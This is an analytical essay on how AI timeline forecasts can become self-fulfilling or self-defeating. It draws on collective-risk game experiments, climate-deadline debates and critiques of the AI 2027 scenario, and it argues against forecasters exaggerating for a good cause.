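Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can become more or less accurate because of how people respond to it, including those who build, invest in and regulate AI. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and give Moore's Law as an example. Gordon Moore had noticed how fast computer chips were improving, and the US chip industry made his observation the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Companies, investors and governments planned around that rate of improvement, and companies expected to fall behind their rivals if they didn't match it. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

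How self-fulfilling a forecast can be depends on how strongly people respond to it. Suppose everyone comes to believe that the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 is q. The table shows what the true probability would then be under three hypothetical responses.

| How people respond | True probability | If they believe "It won't come" | If they believe "30%" | If they believe "It will come" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
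| They invest a little more | 24% + 0.2q | 24% | 30% | 44% |
| They invest far more | 3% + 0.9q | 3% | 30% | 93% |
| They slow AI down | 36% − 0.2q | 36% | 30% | 16% |

The honest forecast is 30% in every row, because only that number is still right after people have heard it. In the first row, a confident prediction makes AGI noticeably more likely but is still badly overconfident. Chipmakers were probably closer to the second row, where almost any forecast comes true if enough people believe it. In the last row, a warning works so well that it will probably look like a false alarm. A confident denial also changes the outcome. In the first row, it reduces investment but leaves people unprepared for the 24% chance that AGI comes anyway.

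Nobody has measured which row describes AI, and different countries may respond differently to the same forecast.

### The case for naming an exact danger line

The best evidence for speaking with certainty comes from experiments on how groups deal with a shared danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

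The researchers varied what the players knew about the danger line (the number of chips the group needed) and the size of the loss.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Line at 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Line between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
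| Line between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the players didn't know the line, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of escaping. The other four had chances of 7% to 20%, and none of them escaped.

The payoffs explain the difference. With the line at 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If everyone buys 15, each player ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy their share pushes the group below the line and ends up with €22.75. Because cheating leaves a player with less money, players can trust one another's pledges. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that under these conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement".

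If the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each player wants the others to buy it. Players in these groups proposed higher targets than players in the other groups, but about four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

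Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't create this problem. If the loss is somewhere between €10 and €20, a player who holds back one chip that the group needs to meet a known threshold still saves less than €1 and costs everyone at least €10.

How precisely do players need to know the line? A player should keep paying if a missing chip costs them more than it saves:

15 ÷ w > 1 − 0.05

where w is the width of the range in chips. The range can therefore be about 15.8 chips wide at most. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with ranges on either side of the limit. When the line was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups escaped for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance. When it was between 140 and 160, no group escaped. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from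 98% with an exact line to 80%, 55%, 46% and finally 18% as the range widened.

An advocate of confident forecasts could draw strong support from this. Any honest range for AGI is much wider than that, so an honest forecaster may be leaving everyone with the outcome in the lower half of the table. Suppose the line really is somewhere between 100 and 200, and a speaker whom everyone trusts announces that it is exactly 150. If the group believes this and buys 150 chips, it has an even chance of escaping, and its members get €25 each on average. The groups that heard the honest range ended up with about €19 each at best, so in this game the lie would leave people better off on average.

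### Does a vague date let everyone delay?

The same advocate might say that people put off action when they don't know the deadline. Other researchers have tested this more directly than Barrett and Dannenberg, whose game sets a threshold for effort, not a date.

Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, had 41 groups of six players try to collect a fixed sum over several rounds. If a group failed, its players had a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Some groups knew the game would last ten rounds. Others knew only that it would last ten on average and could end as early as round eight or, in a third version, round six.

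Players who didn't know the deadline paid earlier, and the more uncertain it was, the more they paid in the first five rounds, which is the opposite of what the advocate expects. When people have a definite date, they know how long they can safely wait. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, which simulates a similar game, players put off paying for as long as they could.

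Uncertainty about the deadline still did harm. Just over 65% of the groups with a fixed deadline collected enough money, and about as many did under mild uncertainty, but fewer succeeded when the game could end at round six. Contributions also became less equal, with some players giving much more than their share and others much less. With only 12 to 15 groups in each version, the evidence for the drop in success isn't very strong. But the results suggest that a forecast like "it could come within two years, though it probably won't" can get people to start early, provided they believe the early part of the range.

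Better evidence can also achieve some of what the advocate hopes to achieve by exaggerating. In Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 240 people in Australia played a ten-round game in which the required sum could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. Those groups contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups that learned nothing new. Seven of the ten informed groups would have met a requirement of $120, compared with three of the ten uninformed groups. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Learning only that the sum was between $84 and $156 made little difference.

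Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that, in earlier work, groups cooperated more when they faced a threshold of uncertain location than when they faced no threshold. It is therefore still worth warning people honestly about a danger that nobody can locate exactly.

### Does AI resemble the game?

AI is like the game in having few major players, since a few companies and two governments control most of the frontier. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a philosophy paper, argues that a large emitter has reason to act if it is confident that enough of the others will. The same could be true of a large AI developer.

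The differences between the experiment and AI forecasting matter more. The students believed in the 150 chips because the experimenters had set the number and would enforce it. Nobody sets the line for AI or knows where it is. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce the uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero, and they have far more data than anyone forecasting AGI. A speaker who claims to know the line can persuade people only until events or a rival expert expose the claim, and after a missed date people would trust honest warnings less. The public also hears many speakers, so if one says 2027, another 2035 and a third "not for decades", listeners end up with a wide range however certain each speaker sounds.

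Forecast dates also differ from the information that helped the students, who knew how much they had to do to be safe. A company can't learn from "AGI will arrive in 2028" how much testing is enough, and a government can't learn from it which abilities are too dangerous to build. A confident statement about either would be closer to the experiment, but the best-known forecasts are about dates.

In the game, nobody gains by crossing the line, whereas an AI company may expect to make a fortune by crossing it first, and a government may expect a military advantage. A player who cheats by buying no chips loses €9.75 when the line is known exactly. If that player also won a private prize of €10 for cheating, they would come out €0.25 ahead, and knowing the line would no longer keep the group cooperating. A confident forecast of an early date makes the prize for an AI company or government look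 closer.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the payoffs rather than pretending to know where the line is. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer changed them by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game, a fine of €1 for every missing chip would make it worth buying all twenty wherever the line was. An AI version might make access to advanced chips depend on accepting inspections. That would be hard to negotiate, but nobody would have to overstate a forecast.

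### What a near date does to a race

Critics of confident forecasts fear that AI is in one of the first two rows of the table, where a prediction speeds up what it predicts. Belsunces Gonçalves says hype creates the illusion of a closing window of opportunity, which leaves investors afraid of missing out. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, describes the next step, in which venture capitalists fund something because people are excited about it and the money then helps it win.

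She objects that the smooth story in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes the future look inevitable and gives readers little idea of what they could change. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it depressing.

The *AI 2027* writers insist that they were predicting, not recommending. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they write of self-fulfilling prophecy, "We emphatically are not doing this". Huang reports that Kokotajlo told her he didn't expect the scenario to influence events that much, preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people pulling strings, and planned to publish policy recommendations later. She thinks he underrates his influence, and she seems to be right, since JD Vance read the scenario within weeks.

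The plot may also teach a lesson that the writers didn't intend. In both endings, China steals the leading American company's model and is then only a few months behind. In the hopeful ending, the company uses that lead to slow down and make its AI safer. A reader could reasonably conclude that a country needs a bigger lead to be careful, and so should go faster now. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The story still leaves readers with the impression that the main alternative to racing is to win the race and then pause briefly.

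Investment in AI has soared while forecast timelines have shortened, but the models have also improved and attracted paying customers, which would draw investors without any forecasts. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the products. Money can't make an unworkable method work, but it can determine which company wins and how soon, which is enough to worry anyone who wants more time for safety. Specialists disagree about how much the race to build AGI matters compared with other dangers. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI.

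Feedback can also mislead forecasters. Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment as one sign of where AI is going, because investors have money at stake. They warn, though, that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, which can lead both groups to make the same mistakes. If investors are spending because of the forecasts, forecasters who count that spending as evidence are counting the same opinion twice.

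### Lessons from climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have used a confident deadline to change behaviour, and their experience shows some of the possible effects. In 2018 the IPCC concluded that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away. Headlines turned this into "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase to the near end of that range. Company leaders who say an AI capability could arrive "as early as" a certain year are also giving the near end of a range.

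The deadline did rouse people. Asayama and colleagues link it to school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They still think it could do more harm than good, for several reasons, some of which apply to AI more than others.

- **Politicians can move the deadline instead of meeting it.** They might allow temperatures to overshoot and come back down, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth to buy time without cutting emissions. An AI deadline is even easier to move, since officials can redefine AGI.
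- **People neglect whatever seems less urgent.** This draws on research into scarcity, which found that people short of time or money focus on the immediate problem and borrow too much against the future. In AI policy, that could mean neglecting slow work such as negotiating international agreements.
- **Emergency talk can serve other causes.** Someone who calls for emergency action can't control which action follows. A rushed national AI project with little outside scrutiny would be one possibility.
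- **The warning mostly reaches people who are already worried**, and alienates others.

Asayama and colleagues present no measurements to support their arguments, and they concede that a deadline may increase urgency. It is hard to say that a climate movement without a deadline would have achieved more. Mike Hulme, one of the colleagues, later went further and told Grist that the danger of the 1.5 °C goal was that it was always practically impossible. A deadline people can't meet may lead them to give up.

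Forecasts framed as deadlines can also cause a problem after the date passes. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 *Nature* essay in which seven prominent figures gave the world three years to meet a set of targets. Once the three years were up, campaigners had to explain why people should keep trying when it was supposed to be too late. AI forecasters who say "we have until 2027" may face the same question.

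The claim that dramatic forecasts push aside slower work has also been made about AI specifically. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that company leaders talked up future catastrophe to distract politicians from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the push to weaken the Act. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent drop in concern about present harms, but they tested members of the public, not busy officials. Kayser-Bril's complaint is also about the subject of the warnings, so it would apply even if the speakers gave careful probabilities.

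### May a forecaster exaggerate for a good cause?

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may feel that a little exaggeration is justified. The game's result seems to support this view, since the lie about 150 chips left players better off on average.

But the lie works there only because the liar knows how people will respond. A forecaster who overstates the chance of AGI can't know whether listeners will slow down, as in the last row of the table, or race, as in the first two. If they race, the exaggeration increases the danger. The forecaster has also taken a decision away from people who might have chosen differently had they known the forecaster's real estimate, and who can't object because they don't know they were misled. Others can use the same excuse. An investor who thinks AI will cure diseases has just as good a motive for overstating the chance, and a sceptic who privately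 gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 has just as good a motive for saying "never" to slow the race.

Forecasters can be blunt about a serious danger without overstating its likelihood. The usual defence of overstatement, that careful language is too weak for such a danger, misses this distinction. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that society is "massively underpreparing" for very powerful AI, and in the next paragraph gives such AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. The writer thinks it more likely than not within ten years, which is enough to justify the strong words. A useful test is whether listeners would feel misled if they learned the speaker's private probability, and in this case they wouldn't.

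Vivid stories are harder to judge by this test. Lifland says that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that the team included two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think them overconfident. He also says that Kokotajlo's median was around 2027 when they began writing and was later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they left it, though all of them still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. That choice is understandable, but few readers would guess that a date in a forecast had been kept partly to save work.

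Asayama and colleagues argue that scientists have a duty to correct a misleading deadline even when it comes from their own side, because silence looks like agreement. They wanted the IPCC to challenge "12 years" in public, and accepted that activists might resent it. *AI 2027* did eventually add a note to the top of its page saying that its writers' medians had been later than 2027, but only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication and six months after Vance said he had read the scenario.
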